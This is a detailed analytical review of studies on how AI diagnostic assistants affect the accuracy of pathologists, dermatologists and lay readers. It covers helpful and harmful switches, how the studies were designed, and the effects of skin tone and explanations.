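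The eleven pathologists made 14 more correct diagnoses with the assistant than without it, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.184): an assistant with no real effect would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval ranges from slight harm to a worthwhile benefit, so the result doesn't show that the assistant was useless either.

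### Leaving out two readers

The result became significant (p = 0.045) when Kiani and colleagues left out the two unclassified pathologists. The other nine went from 635 to 655 correct diagnoses out of 720. The paper calls this a sensitivity analysis, a check on whether a result depends on a particular choice, and explains that the nine had well-defined levels of experience.

That is a weak reason to set aside the eleven-reader result. The two unclassified pathologists had the highest unaided accuracy of any group and were the only ones to get worse with the assistant, so removing them was bound to improve the average. They are also plausible users, since a pathologist a year out of general training may well be on call at night. Their unusual background is no reason to expect the assistant to affect them differently from everyone else.

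The timing of the nine-reader analysis is also a reason for caution. The November 2019 preprint by Uyumazturk and colleagues already puts the other two readers in a separate category, so the researchers did not invent that category to rescue the result. But the preprint reports no separate analysis of the nine and concludes that assistance did not improve overall accuracy. The nine-reader analysis appeared in the journal version three months later, which suggests that the researchers added it after they knew the main result. A p-value just under 0.05 is weaker evidence when it comes from the second of two analyses.

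Chance could also explain much of the contrast between the two groups. The excluded pathologists lost a net 6 correct answers out of 160, which a few slips in the aided session could have caused. But the nine readers' gain of 20 out of 720 is proportionally smaller, so if the loss was only chance, the gain might be too.

The statistical model, as the paper describes it, accounts for differences in pathologists' accuracy and slides' difficulty, but not for some pathologists benefiting more from the assistant than others. Its p-values therefore probably understate the uncertainty about how a new group of pathologists would respond.

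The nine-reader analysis is best read as a reason to run a larger study, because it can't establish that the assistant helps pathologists in general. Kiani and colleagues rely on it more than the abstract suggests. In the discussion, they compare the model's 84% accuracy with 88% for unaided pathologists, but 88% matches the average for the nine readers, while all eleven averaged about 90%.

### What the odds ratios mean

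The small overall change is the net result of two large effects in opposite directions. Kiani and colleagues separated the readings by whether the model had been right or wrong about that slide for that pathologist, then compared aided and unaided accuracy within each group and reported the results as odds ratios.

The odds of a correct diagnosis are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. A pathologist who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. An odds ratio is the odds with assistance divided by the odds without it, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

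The odds ratio was 4.289 (95% confidence interval 2.360 to 7.794) when the model was right and 0.253 (0.126 to 0.507) when it was wrong, based on 1,482 and 278 observations respectively. Each reading of a slide counts as one observation, so there were 741 aided readings in the first group and 139 in the second, each paired with the same pathologist's unaided reading of the same slide.

An odds ratio of 0.253 means that the odds of a correct diagnosis, rather than accuracy itself, fell to about a quarter. For a pathologist who starts with 90% accuracy, wrong advice would reduce the odds from 9 to about 2.3, which is an accuracy of 69%. Correct advice would raise the odds to about 38.6, which is an accuracy of 97%. Both change the odds by a factor of about four, but the pathologist would lose about 20 percentage points from wrong advice and gain only about 7 from correct advice, because someone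 who is already right nine times in ten has little room to improve.

The paper doesn't give the pathologists' overall aided accuracy separately for correct and incorrect model predictions, but its figures for each tumour grade imply both. When the model was correct, the pathologists gave 725 correct diagnoses out of 741, or 97.8%. When it was wrong, they gave 79 out of 139, or 56.8%. Working back from the odds ratio suggests that they were right about 80% of the time when they read the same slides unaided. This estimate is rough because the ratio applies to a given pathologist reading a given slide, not to the group average.

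On that estimate, the group made between 30 and 35 fewer correct diagnoses because of wrong advice, and between 45 and 50 more because of correct advice. The net effect was positive because the assistant was right more than five times as often as it was wrong. A less accurate model with the same influence could have made the pathologists less accurate overall.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Boppana, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) call the experiment one of the clearest demonstrations in liver pathology that AI can both help and harm. They add that few studies since have examined how pathologists behave when a model fails.

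### How often the specialists went along with a wrong model

Kiani and colleagues conclude that wrong predictions can mislead even expert subspecialists, and report that the effect held at every level of experience. They don't give separate figures for the specialists when the model was wrong, but the totals limit how often those specialists could have been misled.

The three gastrointestinal specialists made 9 mistakes in 240 aided readings. If the model was wrong for them about as often as for everyone else, they saw wrong advice about 38 times. There were only two possible diagnoses, so a specialist who answered wrongly after wrong advice had to be agreeing with the model. The specialists therefore agreed with a wrong model in at most 9 of about 38 readings, or roughly a quarter.

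The other eight pathologists agreed with the model's wrong answers far more often. All eleven together made 60 mistakes when the model was wrong. If the specialists made at most 9 of those, the others made at least 51 in about 101 readings, or about half. They would have made some of these mistakes without the assistant, so not all of them were changes from a right answer to a wrong one. But the difference suggests that knowing the disease protected the specialists considerably, as it seemed to protect the dermatologists in the skin studies.

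An odds ratio can make this protection hard to see. With the same odds ratio of 0.253, a specialist who starts at 95% accuracy would fall to 83%, while a trainee who starts at 75% would fall to 43%.

### Harder tumours

Kiani and colleagues measured difficulty by tumour grade, from grade 1 (well differentiated) to grade 3 (poorly differentiated). The counts in the table follow from the proportions and confidence intervals in the paper.

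| Readings | Grades 1 and 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, all slides | 706 of 770 correct (91.7%) | 84 of 110 correct (76%) |
| Aided, model right | 654 of 666 correct (98.2%) | 71 of 75 correct (94.7%) |
| Aided, model wrong | 68 of 104 correct (65.4%) | 11 of 35 correct (31%) |
| Aided, all slides | 722 of 770 correct (93.8%) | 82 of 110 correct (74.5%) |

The model was wrong in 32% of readings of grade 3 tumours, compared with 14% for the lower grades. As a result, the assistant brought no net gain on grade 3 tumours, where pathologists most needed help. They made 84 correct diagnoses on these tumours without it and 82 with it, so the whole net gain came from the lower grades.

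Kiani and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have relied more on the model when a case was hard. The pathologists gave the model's wrong answer in 24 of 35 readings (69%) of grade 3 slides, compared with 36 of 104 readings (35%) of the easier slides. This would fit the skin study, where experts were more likely to switch to the network's diagnosis if they were unsure of their own.

Another possible explanation, besides greater reliance, is that a grade 3 tumour may have features that lead both the pathologist and the model to the wrong diagnosis. For example, some hepatocellular carcinomas form round, gland-like structures that resemble those of cholangiocarcinoma. A pathologist who sees these might make the wrong diagnosis with or without the assistant, and would then appear to have followed the model.

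The paper compares 31% accuracy on grade 3 slides after wrong advice with 76% without advice, which may overstate the effect of the wrong advice. The 76% covers all 110 unaided readings of grade 3 tumours, including the 75 where the model was right. If those 75 were easier, the pathologists' unaided accuracy on the other 35 would have been below 76%.

The published numbers don't show how much wrong advice lowered accuracy on grade 3 readings. The pathologists got 84 of these readings right unaided. If those included all 75 where the model was right, the pathologists got only 9 of the 35 where it was wrong, or 26%. They got 31% of those 35 right with the model's advice, so in that case wrong advice did no net damage. If the 84 instead included all 35 where the model was wrong, accuracy on those fell from 100% to 31%. Neither extreme is likely. The odds ratio of 0.253, which compares readings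 of the same slides, shows that wrong advice lowered accuracy over all grades, but the paper doesn't report the size of the drop for grade 3.

The sample is also small, because the 110 readings cover only ten grade 3 tumours, each read by all eleven pathologists. The 35 readings with wrong advice could have come from as few as four of those tumours. The paper's interval around the 31% figure, from 18.5% to 48%, was calculated as if each reading were independent. If most of the pathologists went wrong on the same unusual tumour, the true uncertainty is greater.

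### The pathologists' part in the model's errors

The model's diagnosis for a slide depended on which patches the pathologist uploaded. To score the model, Kiani and colleagues averaged the probabilities from each pathologist's patches and took the diagnosis above 50% as its prediction. The prediction for the same slide could therefore be correct for one pathologist and wrong for another.

They discuss this when they try to explain why, to their surprise, pathologists with the assistant did better than either the pathologists or the model alone. The evidence that they did better than unaided pathologists comes from the nine-reader analysis, so there may be less to explain than the researchers assume. Their explanations still help clarify what the model's 84.2% accuracy means.

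Some of the model's 139 wrong predictions may have been easy to dismiss. With the 50% cutoff, the researchers counted an error even if the model gave only 52% to the wrong cancer, and a pathologist could ignore a model that was almost undecided. Pathologists also had to upload patches when they thought the diagnosis was obvious, and may have chosen them carelessly. The model would then make mistakes on slides where nobody needed its advice. If either explanation is right, a model that made clearer mistakes on harder slides could do more damage.

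Kiani and colleagues also point out that the model saw only small pieces of each slide, while the pathologist could see how the whole tumour was arranged. The model and the pathologist would then make partly different mistakes, and a pathologist who knew when to trust the model would do better than either alone. The skin researchers found something similar when they averaged readers' votes with the network's probabilities.

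The choice of patches also complicates the odds ratios, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose a pathologist misreads a slide during the aided session and uploads a patch from an unrepresentative corner of the tumour. The model gives the wrong diagnosis and the pathologist records it, but reads the same slide correctly in the unaided session. The analysis would attribute the error to wrong advice, although the pathologist's misreading came first and helped produce that advice.

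The same problem can exaggerate the benefit. When a pathologist recognises the tumour, picks a typical patch and gets a correct prediction, the prediction seems to have caused the correct diagnosis. Both odds ratios could therefore overstate the model's influence, though it is hard to know by how much. Researchers could test this by running the model on one fixed set of patches per slide and sorting the readings by those results instead. Kiani and colleagues published the patches uploaded from the slides and the pathologists' results, so others could attempt at least part of this check.

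Patch selection might also make the model less useful as a second opinion. A pathologist who suspects cholangiocarcinoma may look for the most gland-like area and upload that. The model would then classify the tissue that the pathologist had already found convincing.

A model that reads the whole slide avoids these problems. *Deep Learning to Enhance Diagnosis and Management of Intrahepatic Cholangiocarcinoma* describes one that Beaufrère and colleagues trained on 90 slides without marking which type of tumour each area contained. On 47 external validation slides, it matched the reference diagnosis for 96% of hepatocellular carcinomas and 87% of cholangiocarcinomas. Those figures are for the model alone, and pathologists might be less inclined to question the mistakes of a more accurate model.

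### Missing stains and missing diagnoses

Outside the experiment, the pathologists would have had the kind of clinical records and extra stains that the specialist used to confirm the diagnoses. The records might show, for instance, a high level of alpha-fetoprotein in the blood, which points towards hepatocellular carcinoma. The extra stains include immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to mark particular proteins in the tissue.

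Pathologists could use these stains to correct many of the errors in the experiment. Arginase-1 is an enzyme found in liver cells but rarely in cholangiocarcinoma. *An Update of Immunohistochemistry in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* cites a study by Yan and colleagues in which an arginase-1 stain was positive in 85.7% of poorly differentiated hepatocellular carcinomas, compared with only 46.4% for an older stain, HepPar1. If a model wrongly called such a tumour cholangiocarcinoma, the arginase-1 stain would be evidence against that diagnosis about six times in seven.

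Stains do not always identify the type of liver tumour. Sökeland and colleagues describe three patients whose poorly differentiated liver tumours all stained negative for arginase-1. In two, the pathologists diagnosed hepatocellular carcinoma after finding a mutation in the DNA region that controls the *TERT* gene, which is common in that cancer and rare in cholangiocarcinoma. A misleading AI suggestion at the first look could delay the right test or persuade a pathologist that no test is necessary.

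Pathologists rarely have time for such stains during surgery, the situation Kiani and colleagues had in mind. But the experiment did not reproduce those conditions very closely. Its slides came from tissue preserved in formalin and embedded in wax, whereas pathologists usually freeze tissue when they need a quick answer during surgery. Freezing can distort the cells, so both the model and the pathologists might make more mistakes on frozen tissue.

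The even split between the two cancers was also artificial. In practice, hepatocellular carcinoma is at least five times as common, and a pathologist who knows this has reason to doubt a suggestion of cholangiocarcinoma. The same knowledge would make it harder to reject a wrong suggestion of hepatocellular carcinoma.

The pathologists also knew that the answer had to be one of two cancers. The experiment included no metastases, which are tumours that have spread from another organ and are the most common tumours in the liver. Kiani and colleagues also left out tumours that combine the two cancers, which are rare but easily missed. In *Liver Transplantation for Unresectable Biliary Tract Cancers*, doctors had diagnosed 22 of 28 combined tumours as hepatocellular carcinoma before the transplant. The Stanford model could only divide its probability between the two pure cancers, so it could not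 have suggested the right diagnosis for any of the 28.

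## Melanoma or mole, 2020: how often twelve dermatologists switched, and in which direction

In an experiment on skin lesions, Maron and colleagues directly counted how many correct diagnoses twelve dermatologists lost by accepting a network's wrong advice. The liver study's published figures allow only a rough estimate of that loss among pathologists. For every 100 images, the dermatologists gained about 12 correct diagnoses by accepting the network's advice and lost about 4. They also rejected correct advice that would have fixed roughly 15 more.

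### One hundred images each, read twice

The dermatologists were all board-certified and came from nine German university hospitals. Each reviewed a separate set of 100 dermoscopic images, 50 of melanomas and 50 of moles, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. They first called each lesion benign or malignant unaided and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They then did the same while seeing the network's diagnosis, its confidence and their own earlier answer.

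All the images came from the same public archive as the network's training images. The researchers trained 24 versions of the network, each without the 50 images it would later classify, so that no version was tested on lesions it had learned from.

| | Dermatologists unaided | Dermatologists with AI | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.0% | 73.6% | 81.9% |
| Sensitivity | 59.4% | 74.6% | 84.7% |
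| Specificity | 70.6% | 72.4% | 79.1% |

The rises in accuracy and sensitivity were statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.003), but the small rise in specificity was not (p = 0.54). With the network's help, the dermatologists closed about half the gap between their own accuracy and the network's.

The dermatologists' unaided accuracy looks low for specialists, since guessing would give 50%. Maron and colleagues point out that doctors only biopsy lesions that worry them, so the set contained few obvious moles. The researchers also asked for a diagnosis, whereas a dermatologist in a clinic can remove a lesion without being sure it is a melanoma. Sensitivity rose when the researchers counted low-confidence "benign" answers as "malignant".

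### Where the gain came from

The researchers sorted the images by whether the unaided dermatologist and the network had each been right. They left out some images after a quality check, so the shares refer to about 94 images per dermatologist.

| Before the dermatologist saw the advice | Share of images | Dermatologist then switched |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 0% |
| Dermatologist wrong, network right | 27% | 46% (helpful switches) |
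| Dermatologist right, network wrong | 10% | 39% (harmful switches) |
| Both wrong | 8% | 1% |

These figures are enough to calculate the change in accuracy. Let $b$ be the share of images that both get right, $q_+$ the share that only the AI gets right, and $q_-$ the share that only the reader gets right. The reader's unaided accuracy is

$$A_{\text{unaided}} = b + q_-$$

With advice, the reader makes a fraction $h$ of the possible helpful switches and a fraction $s$ of the possible harmful ones. Accuracy becomes

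$$A_{\text{aided}} = b + q_+ h + q_-(1 - s)$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the net gain:

$$\text{net gain} = q_+ h - q_- s$$

For the twelve dermatologists, this is 0.27 × 0.46 − 0.10 × 0.39, or 12.4 points gained minus 3.9 lost. The net gain of 8.5 points matches the observed rise of 8.6 apart from rounding.

The formula assumes that readers keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. That was almost always true here and in the larger dermatology experiment by Küper and colleagues, where readers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 9 of 3,399 cases of agreement. But *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes a study in which clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing AI output, even though the AI had agreed with their original answer in 33 of those cases.

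*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same accounting but estimates the shares by multiplying the accuracies of reader and AI, which assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. For the twelve dermatologists, this would give about 29% and 12%. The observed shares were lower, at 27% and 10%, because the network was slightly more likely to misclassify the lesions that the dermatologists got wrong. The difference hardly matters here, and the formula can also estimate how accurate an AI must be for its advice to break even.

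Most of the gain came from the network being right more often than the dermatologists when they disagreed. The dermatologists switched in 43% of disagreements. Had they switched at that rate regardless of whether the network was right, they would still have gained about 7 points. Maron and colleagues also credit the dermatologists with judging when to trust the network, but that seems to have added only about 1 point.

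The 95% confidence interval is 33% to 58% for the rate of helpful switches and 23% to 56% for the rate of harmful ones. The paper doesn't report a test of the difference between the two rates, and with only twelve readers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Rejecting correct advice

When the network was right and the dermatologist was wrong, the dermatologist rejected its advice 54% of the time. These rejections left about 15 in 100 images misdiagnosed, nearly four times as many as resulted from harmful switches. A dermatologist who always accepted the network's answer would have scored 82%, while one who always chose correctly between their own answer and the network's would have scored 92%, missing only the images that both got wrong.

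Accepting every suggestion would still be risky. Maron and colleagues expect the network to do worse on images from outside the archive, and a dermatologist who had stopped questioning it wouldn't catch the extra errors. But a study that counts only harmful switches would miss the larger of the two losses in this experiment.

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study rejected correct advice far more often. Papers on reliance, including *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), call the helpful switch rate "relative AI reliance" and the share of correct answers that readers keep despite wrong advice "relative self-reliance". Küper and colleagues report both measures, so the same formula can be applied to their results.

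| | Maron and colleagues | Küper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 27% of images | 26% of images |
| Helpful switch rate | 46% | 10% |
| Only the reader right | 10% of images | 11% of images |
| Harmful switch rate | 39% | 14% |
| Net gain | 8.5 points | 1 point |

The two groups had almost the same opportunities to gain and lose, but the group that made fewer harmful switches gained much less. Some of this difference could come from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted the middle of their scale as wrong, so a dermatologist could move a long way towards correct advice without getting credit for a helpful switch. But on average, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating, which suggests that most of them ignored it.

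The dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to accept its advice, whether it was correct or wrong. More trust would not necessarily have made them better at choosing when to follow the AI, but it could still have improved their accuracy, because the AI was right in most disagreements.

People often reject good AI advice outside dermatology too. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, examining the colon and spotting fake videos. People who disagreed with an AI accepted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong.

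Berger and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, had settled each disagreement. That person would have sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as the people who had already given an answer. People may defend a diagnosis once they have made it, or they may repeat a misreading that a new reader would be less likely to make. The second person would have rejected wrong advice less often, only 47% of the time, but overall accuracy would have been 4.5 points higher because the AI was usually right.

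Distrust of machines may have had little effect on how often the dermatologists switched. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) describes an experiment in which dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions. They responded to advice about equally often whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to other people, and the more experienced dermatologists were less likely to heed it. The human advisers were strangers, though, and a dermatologist might listen more to a trusted colleague.

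In the ear study, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of 499 disagreements, and 379 of those final diagnoses were correct. They corrected 384 of their initial errors in 1,300 readings, so the 46 correct diagnoses they changed to incorrect ones made little difference to the total number correct.

### Most switches went towards melanoma

When the dermatologists in the Maron study changed an answer, they changed it from benign to malignant 72% of the time. This is why sensitivity rose by 15 percentage points and specificity by only 2. In a set of 50 melanomas and 50 moles, that means recognising about 8 more melanomas and 1 more mole.

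Unaided, the dermatologists had missed 41% of the melanomas and wrongly called 29% of the moles malignant, so they had more to correct among the melanomas. Maron and colleagues suggest two further reasons. The network was more confident about the melanomas on which dermatologists switched, and doctors may be more willing to change their minds when the new answer is cancer. The second reason makes sense in a clinic, where missing a melanoma is usually the worse mistake.

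The dermatologists also knew that half of the lesions were melanomas. They called only about 44% of them malignant unaided, and about 51% with the network's help. A dermatologist who suspected they had called too few lesions malignant had an extra reason to accept a suggestion of melanoma. In a clinic, where most lesions are moles, the same reasoning would favour calling a lesion benign.

Sensitivity can rise even if readers dismiss some melanomas on the network's advice after recognising them at first. The dermatologists switched from a correct to an incorrect diagnosis on about 4 of every 100 images, and the published totals fit almost any split of those 4 between melanomas and moles. If these switches went in the same directions as switches in general, about 1 of the 4 was a melanoma that the dermatologist reclassified as a mole.

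### Agreement raised confidence, even in wrong answers

The dermatologists' mean confidence rating was 65.0% of the maximum without the network and 66.8% with it. The average barely changed because their confidence rose from 67% to 79% when the network agreed with them and fell from 62% to 44% when it disagreed.

| | Dermatologist's confidence unaided | Dermatologist's confidence with AI | Network's confidence |
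|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67.9% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Dermatologist wrong, network right | 60.8% | 46.0% | 65.4% |
| Dermatologist right, network wrong | 63.2% | 47.9% | 32.9% |
| Both wrong | 62.3% | 69.8% | 35.8% |

When the dermatologists and the network were both wrong about an image, the dermatologists became more confident in the wrong answer. They did not switch answers, so these cases do not appear in the net gain, but the added confidence could still affect a patient. A dermatologist who is unsure whether a lesion is harmless might remove it or ask to see it again in three months, but might do neither if the network has reassured them.

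When a dermatologist and the network disagreed, the dermatologist's confidence differed little depending on who was right. It averaged 63.2% when the dermatologist was right and 60.8% when the network was. Tschandl and colleagues, who inferred confidence from answering speed, advised confident experts to ignore the AI. A rule based on the confidence ratings here would have done little to help dermatologists tell the network's correct classifications from its incorrect ones.

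The network's confidence was much more informative, averaging only about 33% when it contradicted a dermatologist who was right. The researchers' scale presumably started at 0% when the network rated the two diagnoses almost equally likely, because the favoured one of two diagnoses would normally have a probability of at least 50%.

The dermatologists made some use of the network's confidence, which averaged 63% in disagreements where they switched and 54% in those where they did not. But they accepted 39% of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct answer, even though the network's confidence in it was typically low. A rule such as "switch only if the network's confidence is above 50%" might have helped, but it is hard to know how much because the averages don't show how many wrong suggestions had high confidence.

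Practice may have changed how readily the dermatologists switched. They did the aided reading in two surveys of 50 images and received their results after the first. From the first survey to the second, the share of disagreements in which they switched rose from 38% to 49%, and their helpful switch rate rose from 39% to 52%. Maron and colleagues think the dermatologists may have learned to use the network better. But the rounded counts suggest that the harmful switch rate did not fall, so the dermatologists may just have become more willing to accept the network's advice. Sensitivity and specificity did not improve significantly between the surveys.

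### The readers and what they knew

The twelve dermatologists were also co-authors of the paper. The lead researcher had invited fifteen people he had worked with before, and twelve completed the study properly. Maron and colleagues say they chose a small group to make sure the participants were conscientious. But colleagues who know a study's purpose and will put their names to the result may be more open to the network's advice than other dermatologists. The twelve also answered under their own names. Küper and colleagues, whose dermatologists were much more sceptical, recruited most of them through a mass email and collected their answers anonymously.

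All twelve became more accurate with the network. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment by the same research group, in which 77 of 109 clinicians did better with AI advice and 31 did worse. Each diagnosed only about 15 images, so some of those declines were probably due to chance.

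Before the aided reading, the researchers told the dermatologists that the network was about 80% accurate, with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 81%. Those figures were close to its actual performance on the test images. A product's advertised accuracy may come from different patients and cameras than those in a doctor's clinic, and a doctor who relied on that figure could defer to the product too often.

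The dermatologists also weren't told the patient's age or medical history, or where on the body the lesion was. These details could reduce harmful switches, but they would also help doctors get more diagnoses right on their own, leaving fewer errors for the network to correct.

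## Later skin studies: better and worse classifiers, and explanations

The skin studies of 2020 mostly used a single network, so they could not show how doctors respond as a classifier improves. Groh, Badri and colleagues gave some doctors a classifier that was right 47% of the time and others one that was right 84% of the time (*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, 2024). Other researchers have varied what the AI shows alongside its diagnosis. In theory, doctors who see the reasons for a suggestion can more easily tell when to reject it.

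### A 47% classifier and an 84% classifier

The doctors in this experiment looked at ordinary photographs of inflamed-looking skin, not dermoscopic images of moles. The set had 364 images of 46 diseases. Eight of the diseases, including eczema, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer that can look like a rash), made up 78% of the images. Doctors typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the website suggested matches from a list of 445 possible diagnoses as they typed. If the AI suggested a diagnosis they had not listed, they could ignore it, add it to their list or put it first. They saw the correct answer before moving on to the next image.

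The weaker classifier was a real network that could name only the eight main diseases or answer "other". The researchers simulated a better classifier by replacing a random 65% of the network's wrong answers with correct ones. They randomly assigned doctors to one of the two classifiers and told them only that the AI was not perfectly accurate.

The main analysis covers 296 board-certified dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians. Without AI help, the dermatologists' first diagnosis was right 27% of the time on the eight main diseases, and the primary care physicians' was right 13% of the time. These figures are low partly because the doctors had only one photograph, could not question the patient, and had no short list of diagnoses to choose from. With the weaker classifier, accuracy rose to 36% for dermatologists and 22% for primary care physicians. The stronger classifier added about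 8 more percentage points on average, which put primary care physicians about 4 points above unaided dermatologists.

Dermatologists recognised the lymphoma in 18% of its images without AI, 26% with the weaker classifier and only 31% with the stronger one, even though the stronger one was right five times in six. They rarely diagnosed it in patients who had something else, with or without AI.

Better advice also helped people without medical training in a trial described in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026). Participants identified 7.9% of skin problems from photographs with a web search, 22.8% with an AI tool, and 36.2% when a panel of dermatologists supplied the answers through the tool's interface, so most users still got the diagnosis wrong even with the dermatologists' help.

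The doctors in the Groh experiment were much more willing to add a correct suggestion to their list than to put it first. Among primary care physicians with the weaker classifier, the share of lists containing the right disease rose from 17% to 47%, but the share with the right disease in first place rose by only 9 percentage points. The classifier was right on about 57% of the images of the main diseases. The physicians therefore seem to have added more than half of the correct suggestions they had not thought of, but ranked only about a fifth of them first.

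The page layout contributed to this. The button for making the suggestion the first diagnosis was at the top of the three options for half of the doctors and at the bottom for the other half. Doctors who saw it at the bottom chose it 9 percentage points less often, and their first diagnoses were less accurate, by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 among primary care physicians. Changing the button's position made about as much difference as using the weaker classifier.

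### Wrong suggestions rarely displaced a right diagnosis

When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell by only 1.2 points in both groups, and neither drop was statistically significant. But at that stage, the doctors could only keep their answer or accept the AI's suggestion, so a wrong suggestion could never improve accuracy. The entire drop therefore came from doctors abandoning correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

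The drop was small partly because the doctors' accuracy was low to begin with. If they were right as often on these images as on the others, the dermatologists gave up about 4% of their correct diagnoses and the primary care physicians about 9%. If they found these images harder, the rates would be higher, but probably still well below the 39% among the twelve dermatologists in the study by Maron and colleagues.

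The experiment made wrong suggestions fairly easy to resist. A half-convinced doctor could add the suggestion to the list and keep the original diagnosis, whereas Maron's dermatologists had to choose between benign and malignant. Some of the wrong suggestions were also implausible. Whenever the network's output was "other", the website picked one of the rarer diseases at random, so it might suggest a keloid scar for a widespread rash.

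Doctors were more likely to adopt an incorrect AI suggestion when all three of their own diagnoses were also wrong. In these cases, dermatologists ranked the AI's suggestion first 10% of the time, and primary care physicians did so 14% of the time. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't change accuracy, but it might lead to a different and more harmful treatment.

The doctors also seem to have learned how far to trust their classifier. The weaker and stronger classifiers made the same prediction on 236 images. On these images, dermatologists changed their lists 40% of the time with the weaker classifier and 47% with the stronger one. For primary care physicians, the figures were 54% and 61%. The most likely reason for the difference is that doctors with the stronger classifier had seen it get more of the other images right.

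Doctors using a better classifier might therefore see fewer mistakes but accept a larger share of them. Groh and colleagues don't report acceptance separately for the wrong predictions among those 236. Most of the predictions were correct, so the extra trust could have been harmless or even helpful.

### Light and dark skin

The researchers classified skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), and counted types 1 to 4 as light and types 5 and 6 as dark. Unaided, dermatologists' first diagnoses were 5 points less accurate on dark skin, and primary care physicians' were 3 points less accurate. Some diseases look different on dark skin. For example, the ring-shaped rash of Lyme disease is usually red or pink on light skin but can be brown, black or purple on dark skin.

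Familiarity with dark skin seems to matter for primary care physicians. Among those whose patients were mostly or all white, the gap was 7 points when the researchers accepted a correct answer in any of the three diagnoses. Primary care physicians were somewhat more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist, which could make up for some of their mistakes. But both groups of doctors recommended a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma less often when the skin was dark.

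With the weaker classifier, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin grew by another 5 points among primary care physicians but did not clearly grow among dermatologists. The classifier was about equally accurate on both skin tones, at 58% on dark skin and 56% on light skin for the eight main diseases, so its equal accuracy did not produce equal benefits for patients.

Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompted generalists to consider diseases they didn't know how to rule out on dark skin. This might explain why they would accept more wrong suggestions, but wrong suggestions cannot account for much of the change. The gap also grew by about 5 points when the researchers gave credit for the right disease anywhere on the list, and adding a wrong disease cannot lower that score. More likely, the physicians rejected more of the correct suggestions on dark skin, perhaps because they did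 not recognise the disease even after the AI named it. On dark skin, the network may also have been right more often about the images the physicians had already got right.

In a later experiment, AI suggestions seemed to narrow the gap in diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave 153 primary care physicians suggestions that were right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnoses were 4.6 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin without AI, and 2.9 points less accurate with it. Among 623 members of the public distinguishing melanomas from moles, the gap fell from 3.3 points to 1.7. Xu and colleagues, who include Groh, write that the 84%-accurate classifier in the earlier experiment had also reduced the gap among primary care physicians. They conclude that an AI's accuracy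 strongly affects whether it makes diagnosis more equal.

The evidence for this is weak. Neither reduction was statistically significant (p = 0.64 for the physicians and 0.36 for the public), and chance could also explain the physicians' original gap (p = 0.069). The researchers also picked images on which their network did well, to make its advice right about 79% of the time, but its average accuracy across the four main diseases in their test data was 48%. A clinic that used the same network on all its patients might see results closer to those from Groh's weaker classifier.

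### Four ways to present the same prediction

Xu and colleagues were mainly interested in explanations. The members of the public had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma and then judged 12 photographs, of which the AI classified 10 correctly and 2 incorrectly. The researchers assigned each person to one of four displays:

- the prediction and the network's confidence in it
- a Grad-CAM heatmap of the areas that most influenced the network
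- three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a short explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can analyse images.

In this study, all three similar images supported the AI's answer, whereas Tschandl and colleagues showed matches for every possible diagnosis in their experiment.

The public's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% overall. The table gives the change in percentage points for each display.

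| What the AI showed | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the published version, Xu gives the same figures for the language model, rounded to a gain of 13% and a loss of 21%.

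The written explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly larger with the language model than with a prediction alone (p = 0.035). Neither the extra loss from wrong advice (p = 0.108) nor the extra gain from right advice (p = 0.183) was significant on its own. The 21.1-point figure is therefore better evidence that explanations increase reliance than of how much extra harm they do.

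In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the AI hurt the public's performance more when it was wrong than it helped when it was right. This is true per image, but people who start at about 70% accuracy have more room to get worse than to improve. If they started at that level both on images the AI got right and on images it got wrong, the written explanations led them to correct about 45% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and lose about 30% of their right answers when it was wrong. They still gained overall because the AI was right on five images out of six.

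The public's accuracy rose by 11 points on moles but by only half a point on melanomas. When dermatologists in Maron's study changed their answers, they mostly switched towards melanoma, but the public mainly used the AI to correct false alarms. This could save unnecessary visits to a doctor, but it did not help people find more cancers.

### Explanations for a diagnosis that was wrong

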